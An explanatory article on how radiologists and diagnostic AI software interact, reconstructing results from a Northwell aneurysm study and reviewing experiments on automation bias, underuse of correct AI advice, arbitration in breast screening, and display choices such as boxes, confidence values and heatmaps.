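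An earlier presentation of Northwell's work on lung clots gave results for 3,137 scans with a clot. Only the software was right on 3% of them and only the radiologist on 12.5%, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*. If both found the clot in the rest, the radiologists found 97% of the clots and the software 87.5%. But the radiologists had seen the AI output before they reported. When the software alerted a radiologist to a clot they would otherwise have missed, the researchers counted it as found by both, which raised the radiologists' sensitivity and lowered the share credited to the software alone. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, who led the research, said that it was not a study of diagnostic accuracy.

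### The Northwell aneurysm study

Northwell avoided that problem in a later study of Aidoc's aneurysm software, published in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* in September 2026. The software processed 3,856 CT angiograms, scans that use injected dye to show the blood vessels of the brain. It ran in shadow mode, so the radiologists read the scans as usual without seeing its output. Russo explains in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* that independent specialists in brain imaging reviewed the scan when the software and the radiologist disagreed.

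| | AI | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.6% | 71.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 78.2% | 92.7% |
| Aneurysms only this reader found | 55 | 30 |

These figures are enough to reconstruct the other results. The software found 25 more aneurysms than the radiologists (55 − 30), and its sensitivity was 12.8 percentage points higher, so 25 aneurysms are 12.8% of the total, which is about 195. The software found 84.6% of them, or 165. Subtracting the 55 that it alone found leaves 110 that both readers found.

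| | Radiologist reported it | Radiologist did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged it | 110 | 55 | 165 |
| AI did not flag it | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 140 | 55 | 195 |

The zero is suspicious because it means that the software and the radiologist never missed the same aneurysm. The specialists reviewed scans on which the two disagreed, but none of the accounts of the study describes a check of the about 3,600 scans that both had cleared. The researchers appear to have counted all of those as free of aneurysms.

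The number that both missed can be estimated if the two readers' misses were independent, meaning that the radiologists were just as likely to find an aneurysm whether or not the software had found it. The radiologists found 110 of the 165 aneurysms that the software flagged, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of those that it did not flag, the 30 they found were two-thirds of 45, and both readers missed the other 15. In general,

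missed by both = (found only by AI × found only by radiologists) ÷ found by both = 55 × 30 ÷ 110 = 15.

Adding missed aneurysms to the total lowers both sensitivities. The last row of the next table uses an invented number to show what would happen if the two readers tended to miss the same aneurysms.

| Missed by both | True total | AI sensitivity | Radiologists' sensitivity | Found by at least one |
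|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as published | 195 | 84.6% | 71.8% | 100% |
| 15, if misses were independent | 210 | 78.6% | 66.7% | 92.9% |
| 40, if misses tended to coincide | 235 | 70.2% | 59.6% | 83.0% |

Some findings hold in every row. The software has the higher sensitivity, and the 55 aneurysms that only it found are equal to 39% of the 140 that radiologists found, which is the increase in detection reported in headlines about the study. The gains that Mosaic Clinical Technologies reported for its drafts, such as 57.5% for lung nodules or masses on chest X-rays, would also be the same however many findings both readers had missed.

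A larger study has the same gap. Reza Dashti of Stony Brook University presented results from 11,694 CT scans at a 2025 meeting of neurosurgeons, using software from another company, RapidAI. AuntMinnie's *AANS* reports that 524 scans showed an aneurysm. The software found 460 of them, including 150 that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 372, including 63 that the software missed. The total therefore includes only one or two aneurysms that both missed. If the misses were independent, there would have been about 30.

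The 39% is also the most that the Northwell radiologists could have gained. They would have had to accept all 55 of the extra aneurysms the software found and still find the 30 it missed. To avoid extra false positives, they would also have had to reject all 46 of its additional false alarms. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption explicit. The study ran three products for detecting brain bleeds on 4,027 consecutive head CTs from a Swedish emergency hospital, and estimated the combined accuracy of human and AI with what it calls an idealised "logical OR" model. The model counts a bleed as found if either reader found it, and assumes the radiologist's judgement is perfect.

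Goldberg-Stein went further, saying the result suggested that "radiologists using AI will outperform those who do not" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection*). The study could not test this, because the AI ran in shadow mode and no radiologist used it.

The benefit also varied between groups of patients. Among inpatients, the software found 18 extra aneurysms and raised seven false alarms. Among outpatients, it found only four extra aneurysms and raised more false alarms than that. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) gives only the overall result, which could lead an outpatient clinic to expect far too much from the software.

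Many of the extra aneurysms were small, so counting each one as a success may overstate the benefit to patients. According to the 2026 review of AI for neurological conditions, aneurysms under 4 mm have a 0.36% risk of rupture, but radiologists should still report them. Russo quotes Pina Sanelli, the study's senior author, as saying that finding aneurysms early allows doctors to assess the risk and monitor the patient. The study included no follow-up to show whether any patients avoided a rupture.

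### When both readers miss the same disease

How much a radiologist and an AI system can achieve together depends on how far their misses overlap. In Langlotz's hypothetical, the software detects 95% of lung nodules and the radiologist detects 90%. Out of 1,000 nodules, the software misses 50 and the radiologist misses 100. The number that both miss can be anything from 0 to 50:

joint miss rate = AI's miss rate × share of the AI's misses that the radiologist also misses.

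| Share of the AI's 50 misses that the radiologist also misses | Nodules missed by both | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| 10%, if misses are independent | 5 | 0.5% |
| Half | 25 | 2.5% |
| All | 50 | 5% |

Each reader's own sensitivity is the same in every row. In the last row, the radiologist finds 90% of all nodules, but only ones the software has already marked. The pair then detects no more than the software alone, and the radiologist wastes any time spent searching the unmarked parts of the scan. If the misses are independent, the radiologist finds 45 of the software's 50 misses in the same search. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the two sensitivities alone whether a full search by the radiologist is worth the time.

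AI and human misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because some disease is hard for any reader to detect. In the large UK mammography test, the software flagged 91% of the cancers that readers had found at screening but only 25% of the interval cancers. If its misses had been unrelated to the readers', the two figures would have been about the same. Some of the difference arose because some interval cancers were not yet visible at screening.

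Some disease does not show on a scan, so neither a person nor a program can find it there. The neurological review cites research suggesting that CT angiography may miss as many as 21.6% of aneurysms and is most likely to miss small ones. Checking the 3,600 agreed negatives at Northwell would not have found aneurysms that were missing from the images, so the true sensitivities could be lower still.

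AI can also learn from its training data to miss the same findings that radiologists miss. Developers often use radiologists' reports to label the example images, so if radiologists habitually leave out a finding, the software has no examples to learn it from. Paul Yi, a radiologist at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, made this point at a 2026 congress, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *When AI and radiologists miss the same thing*. He warned that biased reports produce biased models, which then influence the next set of reports. At the same session, Mohammad Hossein Mehrizi, who studies how experts work with technology, said that the most dangerous situation is when a radiologist and the AI look at the same thing and "drift together". Neither speaker gave figures for how often this happens.

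Measuring the overlap means looking for disease in scans that both readers cleared. *Worthwhile or Not?*, a 2025 study of aneurysm software on brain MRI, did this in part. Specialists reread every scan the software had flagged, plus 75 randomly chosen scans from each of two groups of patients. They saw the AI results but not the original reports. A random sample can catch some shared misses, but it has to be large. If both readers had missed 15 aneurysms in the 3,600 Northwell scans they both cleared, there would be one in every 240 scans, and specialists who reread 150 of them would probably find none. They would need to reread about 1,000 to find four. Following patients for several years is the alternative, and it works better for cancers, which usually cause symptoms in time, than for small aneurysms, most of which never do.

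A hospital that knew which kinds of case both readers tend to miss could also direct extra checks to them. Reddy argues in *When Accuracy is Not Enough* that random errors are easier to manage than errors that recur in the same clinical situation, and that researchers should report errors by type and setting as a main result. Few researchers do this. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour from human readers, and developers often propose AI as the remedy, but only seven of the 26 mammography studies in Ciurescu's review reported results separately by breast density.

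## How radiologists respond to right and wrong AI readings

Radiologists at Northwell would have had to accept every correct AI mark to find 39% more aneurysms. In practice, radiologists reject some correct marks and accept some wrong ones. Researchers can measure these mistakes by using cases with known diagnoses and comparing radiologists' decisions with and without AI output, or with right and wrong output.

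### Accepting wrong advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists in the experiment graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists wrongly believed came from a new AI product that did not in fact exist. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

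| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, but even the most experienced radiologists chose an incorrect grade more than half the time when it was wrong. The table doesn't show how accurate they were without AI advice, so part of each drop in accuracy may come from losing correct advice. For example, inexperienced radiologists might not have reached 79.7% on their own. A wrong grade also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring grades can lead to the same decision.

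Sánchez treats the result as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, not as an estimate of how often it misleads them at work. The radiologists' decisions didn't affect any patients, and the suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, far more often than those of products in use. At that error rate, the inexperienced group would grade about 62% of mammograms correctly. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists responded in the same way, they would grade about 77% correctly. But they might respond differently to a product that is almost always right, because seeing many correct suggestions in a row would give them more reason to trust the next one.

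### False marks and missing marks

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) later tested radiologists with a real product and its real mistakes in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark, usually on a normal loop or branch of an artery. The radiologists had first seen five examples of correct marks. When they read with the software, they looked at its marks before the original images.

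| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "certainly no aneurysm" where the AI made a false mark: without AI → with AI | 19 → 7 of 30 | 18 → 14 of 30 | 19 → 19 of 30 |
| Recommended a follow-up MRI for a false mark | 9 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
| Sensitivity, per aneurysm | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| Specificity, per patient | 81% → 66% | 70% → 79% | 88% → 94% |

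The false marks clearly influenced only the inexperienced group, trainees with no more than a year in brain imaging. They also gained the most from correct marks and found every aneurysm with the software's help. Their fall in specificity could be due to chance, because each group had only three radiologists. Across all nine radiologists, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

Some of the extra follow-up may have been defensive. Two of the radiologists told Kim's team that they would feel obliged to follow up an AI mark for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. One added that referring doctors become uneasy when they learn of an AI finding, so a radiologist who disagrees with it has to justify the disagreement.

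Many of the nine assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. The study could not test whether this made them careless, because the team had chosen scans for what the software marked, not for what it missed. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment that did test this, in which ten NHS breast screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI marks. On the cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The group was small, and the test set contained many more AI errors than usual.

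A Swedish experiment found a similar but smaller loss in double reading. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three breast radiologists read 758 mammograms without AI and discussed the suspicious ones. Half of the mammograms came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Six weeks later, the radiologists repeated the process with Lunit's Insight MMG, a commercial AI product.

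| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, years earlier | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Nobody had told the radiologists how common cancer was in the set, but they probably noticed that it was common and became readier to call an image suspicious. The software's threshold came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and its output moved the radiologists' own threshold back towards that level. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed without it, missed 39 they had found without it, and raised 71 fewer false alarms.

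In the individual readings, the radiologists changed 168 mammograms from suspicious to clear after seeing the AI output, and only six from clear to suspicious. Of the 168 changes, 57 were wrong because the woman had cancer. The radiologists were more likely to dismiss subtle signs, such as distorted tissue, than calcifications, and they wrongly cleared more small cancers than large ones. Some changes would have happened on any second reading, because radiologists often disagree with their own earlier opinions, but that alone would hardly produce such a lopsided result. Two of the three radiologists also helped write the study, so it is a weak guide to how others would behave.

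### Underusing good advice

Radiologists act on much of the correct advice they receive. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, a 2021 experiment on breast tomosynthesis (a form of mammography that shows the breast in layers), reports that average sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 79.2% with AI, with no loss of specificity. One woman in the experiment had a 15 mm cancer. Eight of the 18 radiologists would have recalled her without AI, and 15 would have with it. The other three still would not have recalled her, although the software had marked the tumour and given her examination its highest score.

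A much larger experiment found no average benefit from AI assistance. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each type of abnormality, then said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray, and in some readings they also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both.

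The AI system, CheXpert, was an academic model that used only the X-ray. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. Combining its output with a radiologist's opinion in the best possible way would have raised the AUC to 0.88. Seeing the AI's output narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and its own by 18%. But their average accuracy did not improve, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

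Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with five experienced chest radiologists, who also saw the X-rays and clinical histories. Such a panel can be wrong, so Agarwal's team tried several other reference standards, including one that excluded cases the panel was uncertain about, and got similar results.

Gains and losses cancel each other out in the average. Seeing the AI output helped when the software gave a very low probability of an abnormality, but reduced accuracy when the probability was in the middle of the range. It helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who had confidently ruled out disease less accurate. People who weigh extra information correctly should never become less accurate on average from seeing it, so the radiologists must have been weighing it incorrectly.

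### Two mistakes in weighing AI evidence

Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists give the AI output too little weight, and they treat it as independent of what they have seen for themselves. Both are easiest to follow in odds, the chance that disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and a probability of 80% is odds of 4. The team's best-fitting model of the radiologists' behaviour can be written as:

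final odds = (radiologist's own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI evidence)^0.26

The strength of the evidence from an AI score is how many times more often the AI gives that score to patients with the disease than to patients without it. On a scale where 1 is full weight, the radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's a weight of 0.26.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia, and the software gives the X-ray a very low score. Patients without pneumonia get such a score nine times as often as patients with it. If the score is new evidence, the radiologist should lower the probability to 10%. A radiologist who gives the score a weight of 0.26 lowers it only to 36%.

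The second mistake can move the radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose the software instead gives a middling score. It gives such a score to 20% of all patients with pneumonia but only 5% of those without, because most healthy lungs score low. A middling score therefore looks like evidence for pneumonia, with a strength of 4. But this radiologist is unsure because of a suspicious shadow, which the software has also processed. Among patients with a similar shadow, the software gives a middling score to 20% of those with pneumonia and 40% of those without, because real pneumonia usually scores higher. For this patient, then, a middling score is evidence against pneumonia.

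Out of 100 patients with such a shadow, 50 have pneumonia. The software gives a middling score to 10 of the patients with pneumonia and 20 of those without it, so the correct probability of pneumonia after a middling score is 10 in 30, or 33%.

| How the radiologist uses the middling score | Probability of pneumonia, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| Allows for the shared shadow and gives the score full weight | 33% |
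| Treats the score as independent and gives it full weight | 80% |
| Treats the score as independent and gives it a weight of 0.26 | 59% |

The last row combines both mistakes. The estimate rises when it should fall, although underweighting the score makes the rise smaller. The radiologists in the experiment behaved this way when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%. Seeing that probability raised their average estimate, whereas weighing it correctly would have lowered it.

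Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how ignoring the overlap would affect the AI evidence, then measured how the radiologists' average error changed when they saw the AI output. The average error across the experiment was 22 percentage points.

| If a radiologist ignores the overlap, the AI evidence appears to | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Point the right way, but no more strongly than it should | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
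| Point the right way, but too strongly | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Point the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The total improvement in a quarter of readings was about equal to the total losses in the other three-quarters. The exact weights depend on the team's statistical model, which they had not specified in advance. The harm from uncertain AI output does not depend on that model, because the team found it by directly comparing readings with and without AI.

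The researchers also calculated who should read each X-ray, given how radiologists behaved. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best arrangement sent most patients to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its output, and few to a radiologist who did. If radiologists had weighed the evidence correctly, many more patients would have gone to a radiologist with AI. The result may differ for software that marks a location or explains a finding, since these radiologists saw only a list of probabilities.

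### Correct flags that arbitrators overrule

When Kelly's team simulated replacing the second reader in UK breast screening with Google's software, they could not say how many of its correct flags arbitrators would dismiss. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same version of the software, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Working in pairs, 22 readers carried out 8,732 arbitrations. Arbitrators reviewed only disagreements at one centre and every recommended recall at the other.

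The researchers compared the original two human readers with a pair in which the software replaced the second reader. In the columns marked "before", a woman counts as flagged if either reader flagged her.

| | One human and AI, before arbitration | One human and AI, after | Two humans, before | Two humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
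| Interval cancers | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Cancers found at the next screen | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 88.2% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 96.5% |

Before arbitration, the human reader and the software together flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers. Arbitrators recalled only 12 of these women, which lost most of the chance to find the cancers earlier. Overall sensitivity ended up almost the same with AI (49.2%) as with two human readers (48.0%). Arbitration also cut false alarms in the AI arrangement, as intended, from about 5,300 to 1,400.

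The fall from 32.4% to 8.8% exaggerates how much good advice the arbitrators rejected. The 32.4% includes cancers that the human first reader flagged. The software alone flagged 27% of the interval cancers but marked the correct place in only 16%, so arbitrators who dismissed the misplaced marks were not rejecting good advice.

In total, the arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer. The researchers knew the tumour's position in 84 of them:

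| What the software had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The tumour and nothing else | 24 |
| The tumour and at least one other place | 20 |
| One of several tumours | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

Only the first group is a simple case of rejecting clear, correct advice. Extra marks may have made the others less convincing. The 93 women averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 among all the women with cancer.

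Arbitrators in the study were also poor at separating the software's early detections from its false alarms. The software flagged about 105 of the women whose cancer appeared between screens or at the next one, and arbitrators overruled 80 of those flags, or 76%. They overruled nearly the same share, 74%, of its flags on women without cancer, but only about 4% of its flags on cancers that human readers had found at the original screening.

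This was not unreasonable given what the arbitrators could see. Excluding cancers found at the original screen, only about 3% of the women the software flagged had cancer. Recalling all of them would have caused about 30 false alarms for each later cancer, and for many of those cancers the software had marked the wrong place. The software displayed boxes without scores, so an arbitrator could not tell a flag that barely passed the threshold from the strongest one.

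Arbitrators had another reason to disagree with the software when earlier mammograms were available, because the software did not use them. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all the women sent to arbitration in the AI arrangement. Some of the overruled cancers may have looked unchanged since those earlier images. When Warren and colleagues asked the readers where the software was unreliable, 12 of the 21 who replied mentioned women with earlier images, and 12 mentioned its tendency to mark harmless calcifications.

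### Checking a colleague and checking a machine

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested whether second readers treat a first opinion differently when it comes from software rather than a colleague. Four radiologists in France acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first opinion came from a commercial AI product for half of the readings and from one of five radiologists for the other half. The second readers saw the first reader's marks as plain boxes that looked the same whatever their source. In a random half of the readings, they were also told the source.

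| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first reading | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy of the final decision | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Sensitivity of the final decision | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Specificity of the final decision | 79.5% | 83.6% |

Second readers improved the AI's readings far more than the radiologists', but not enough to make up for the AI's weaker first readings. When the researchers compared first readings that were equally right or equally wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high if the AI had read first. With that ratio, second readers who were right 50% of the time after a radiologist's reading would be right 68% of the time after an AI reading, which is less than twice as often.

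The researchers interpret this as closer scrutiny of the AI, but some of the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot than a colleague's, even when the comparison holds correctness equal. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's false marks on large harmless calcifications and 46% of those on fine ones, but only 21% of those on harmless lumps. A radiologist is unlikely to mark an obviously harmless calcification, so a colleague's false alarms may be harder to dismiss.

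Second readers, who were told or not told at random who had read first, corrected the first reader more often when they knew (19.1% of cases) than when they did not (13.6%). Knowing the source presumably let them look for the mistakes they expected from that reader, since they had all received a summary of the AI's typical failures. Across both kinds of first reader, they removed about half of the false alarms (193 of 394) but found only 20 of the 52 missed cancers, and they wrongly dismissed 13 of 316 correct detections.

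In another experiment, described by Sánchez, researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, which suggests that people do not trust a machine more just because it is a machine. In most European double reading, the first reader's opinion cannot mislead the second, because each reader forms an opinion before seeing the other's. The French study deliberately removed that protection to observe how second readers behaved.

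### How over-reliance and underuse fit together

Radiologists in Dratsch's study followed AI advice that they should have rejected, while those in Agarwal's gave good advice about a quarter of the weight it deserved. These findings are compatible because someone who gives AI too little weight on average can still accept wrong advice, depending on how sure they were beforehand.

Two hypothetical radiologists both weigh AI evidence the way Agarwal and colleagues estimate radiologists do, and both report disease when they think it is more likely than not. The software gives a strong flag, which it is 20 times as likely to give to a patient with the disease as to one without it.

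| Radiologist's own estimate | Estimate after the AI flag | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (unsure) | 60% | Changes to "disease" |
| 5% (confident there is no disease) | 14% | Stays at "no disease" |

The unsure radiologist shows automation bias if the flag is wrong, and the confident radiologist has rejected good advice if it is right, even though both gave the AI the same weight. The unsure radiologist resembles the trainees who accepted false marks in Kim's study, and the confident one resembles the arbitrators who saw nothing suspicious where the London software had correctly marked a tumour. The weights come from one experiment on chest X-rays, so the example shows how the two findings can coexist, but not how large either effect is elsewhere.

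The experiments also gave radiologists different reasons to trust the software. Dratsch's team began with ten correct suggestions and Kim's with five correct marks. The London arbitrators mostly saw false alarms, since 93% of the women they reviewed did not have cancer. Arbitrators are also there to prevent unnecessary recalls, while a radiologist looking for aneurysms may worry most about missing one. All nine of Kim's readings were a first look at the scan, whereas an arbitrator already had a human opinion to compare with the AI's.

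The software's display also affects how radiologists respond. Dratsch's radiologists received a complete answer, which they could accept without finding anything on the image, while the London arbitrators received a box that they could inspect and reject. When software displays nothing, there is no specific claim to reject. That may explain why the radiologists in the Swedish experiment rarely changed a clear reading to suspicious but often gave up a correct suspicion.

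### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists respond to AI much better than others, but it is hard to tell which ones. In Al-Bazzaz's experiment, the radiologist who did all the second readings dropped 41% of earlier suspicions after seeing the AI output, compared with 21% for the two who shared the first readings. Agarwal's team also found that radiologists differed in how much weight they gave AI evidence.

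In Agarwal's experiment, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with AI, but about half would score slightly better by chance even if AI made no difference to anyone. The figure alone therefore does not show that some radiologists benefit and others do not. A hospital that tested its radiologists on a few dozen scans and gave AI only to those who improved would be selecting them partly by chance.

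Experience gave some protection against wrong advice in the experiments by Dratsch and Kim and their colleagues, but the least experienced radiologists also had the most to gain from right advice, and these effects can cancel out. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a later analysis of their data by Yu and colleagues found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit. They also cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin, in which the radiologists who gained most were those who most accurately judged how often they were right.

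## What helps a radiologist catch AI errors

Hospitals can choose when the AI's output appears, what the screen shows and what radiologists learn about the software beforehand. Changes to these are useful only if they lead radiologists to accept less wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly with few readers and with AI errors far more frequent than a hospital would see.

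### Reading before seeing the AI output

A radiologist who forms an opinion before seeing the AI output has already searched the image and can compare the output with that opinion. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI output with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI output and could then revise them. The table covers the findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least.

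| | Accuracy with X-ray and AI together | Accuracy with X-ray first, then AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

On these figures, reading first would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. In the experiment, it was wrong on 6% of all findings. But both differences could be due to chance, and accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally. When the AI was right, the radiologists who read first raised more false alarms but missed slightly fewer findings.

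They also revised only 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI, and they rated the AI as less useful than the other group did. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each X-ray.

Radiologists in another experiment were much easier to mislead. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan, in which six breast radiologists graded 200 mammograms for suspicion of cancer. The researchers had moved 30% of the AI's suggested grades up or down by one category. Radiologists followed the wrong suggestion in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before grading the mammogram themselves. When they graded first, they abandoned a correct opinion for the wrong suggestion in 33.9% of cases, so reading first helps only radiologists who keep their opinion when it is right. A grade one step from their own may have been easier to accept than a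 finding they had just ruled out.

Reading the scan first and then reviewing the AI's marks may also take longer. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on finding lung nodules on CT, reports that this added an average of 78 seconds per scan, while seeing the marks from the start saved 11 seconds. Neither result was statistically significant. If the 78-second figure is right, a radiologist who reads 20 such scans a day would need another 26 minutes.

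Some radiologists already start without the AI output because it arrives late. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied 148 radiologists who received AI alerts about blood clots in the lungs. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of the alerts arrived after they had opened the scan. A hospital that wants radiologists to form a first opinion without AI would need software that hides its output until they record that opinion. Michael Bernstein, a Brown University researcher, told the journal AJMC (2026) that one possible safeguard was to read each image first without AI and then with it. His study of jurors prompted the suggestion.

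### Saving the result and drawing a box

A mark on the image lets the radiologist check the suspicious spot directly. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues tested the effect of such marks and whether radiologists behave differently when the AI result stays in the patient's file. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

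In the first session, the radiologists worked without AI. In the other three, they believed they were testing different AI programs, but the researchers had made up the results. All three sessions used the same results, of which 78 were right, eight were false positives and four were false negatives. In two of these sessions, the radiologists saw only "normal" or "abnormal" and heard the result read aloud. The researchers said the result would stay in the patient's file in one of these two sessions but not in the other. In the last session, they said the result would stay in the file, and a box outlined the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled abnormal.

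The researchers excluded one radiologist who had doubted the cover story. The table gives the other five radiologists' error rates on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results.

| | No AI | Result saved, no box | Result deleted, no box | Result saved, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers (four false negatives) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Unnecessary CTs (eight false positives) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

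The radiologists made more mistakes on these X-rays in every session with AI than they did alone, although the increase in unnecessary CTs in the last session narrowly missed statistical significance. Deleting the result reduced unnecessary CTs, and the box reduced missed cancers. The other two improvements could be due to chance. The radiologists did better with AI than without it when the result was right, and they detected more cancers when the software drew a box.

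The evidence that deletion and the box help comes from very few readings. Five radiologists reading four X-rays make 20 readings, so the fall from 33.0% to 20.7% means two or three fewer missed cancers. The fall from 86.0% to 80.5% means about two fewer unnecessary CTs in 40 readings. The session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times. All six radiologists are also listed as authors of the paper, though they learned the study's real purpose only at the end.

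It is also unclear why the box would help with missed cancers, because the X-rays with false negatives had no box. Bernstein's team suggests that boxes saved the radiologists effort on the other X-rays and left them more attention for the unmarked ones. However, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the software missed a cancer in the eye-tracking experiment on NHS breast screening readers, their fixation rates fell, which suggests a less thorough search. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) examined how boxes affect gaze on chest X-rays, but it had only three readers and its main analysis left out false boxes.

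A saved AI result might influence radiologists more in a hospital, where a lawyer could later ask why they had overruled it, a risk nobody in the experiment faced. Deleting the results could remove that risk, but hospitals need them to check how their radiologists use the software.

### Showing a confidence value

Confidence values could help radiologists find the AI readings that most need checking, but only if wrong readings tend to get lower values. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), a model working alone rated its confidence 10 out of 10 for every prediction it got wrong.

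Radiologists may also mistake the value for the probability that the AI is right. The score displayed in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) is not that probability. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, avoided this problem by showing how often predictions of each kind were right. When their software classified a lung nodule as malignant with high confidence, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 25% when its confidence was low. A radiologist who saw only the word "high" would probably have expected much better than 38%.

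*Is a score enough?* proposes showing two error rates with each score. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged scans that show no disease, and the false omission rate is the share of unflagged scans that do. The software would calculate both as if the patient's own score were the threshold. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients with 1% prevalence, the false discovery rate would be 80% for a scan that scored exactly at the high threshold and 96% for one at the low threshold. The radiologist would know that even a high score was usually a false alarm. The article presents the proposal as a hypothesis for others to test. The rates depend on prevalence, so each hospital would have to calculate its own.

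### Giving explanations

The most common explanation is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the software's output. If the colour falls on a rib or a side marker instead of the lung, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the result. In Pesapane's experiment, heatmaps roughly halved the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists followed, and the least experienced radiologists benefited most. The share fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when radiologists saw the AI output first and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they saw it second.

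Heatmaps may help radiologists less with real AI errors than with the ones in this study, which Pesapane's team created by changing the suggested grades. If the heatmaps still reflected the software's original output, they would not have matched the false grades, and a careful reader could have noticed. When the software itself makes a mistake, the heatmap shows what led to it and may look convincing. The radiologists also used the heatmaps in the last of three sessions with the same mammograms, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

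Ewals and colleagues found no such benefit from written explanations. Twenty Dutch radiologists assessed seven chest CTs, first alone and then with AI. Half of them also saw the characteristics of each nodule, such as its size, margin and solidity. That group did not change their assessments significantly more or less often than the others, and their trust in the software fell. The researchers suggest that the listed characteristics did not always support the software's assessment.

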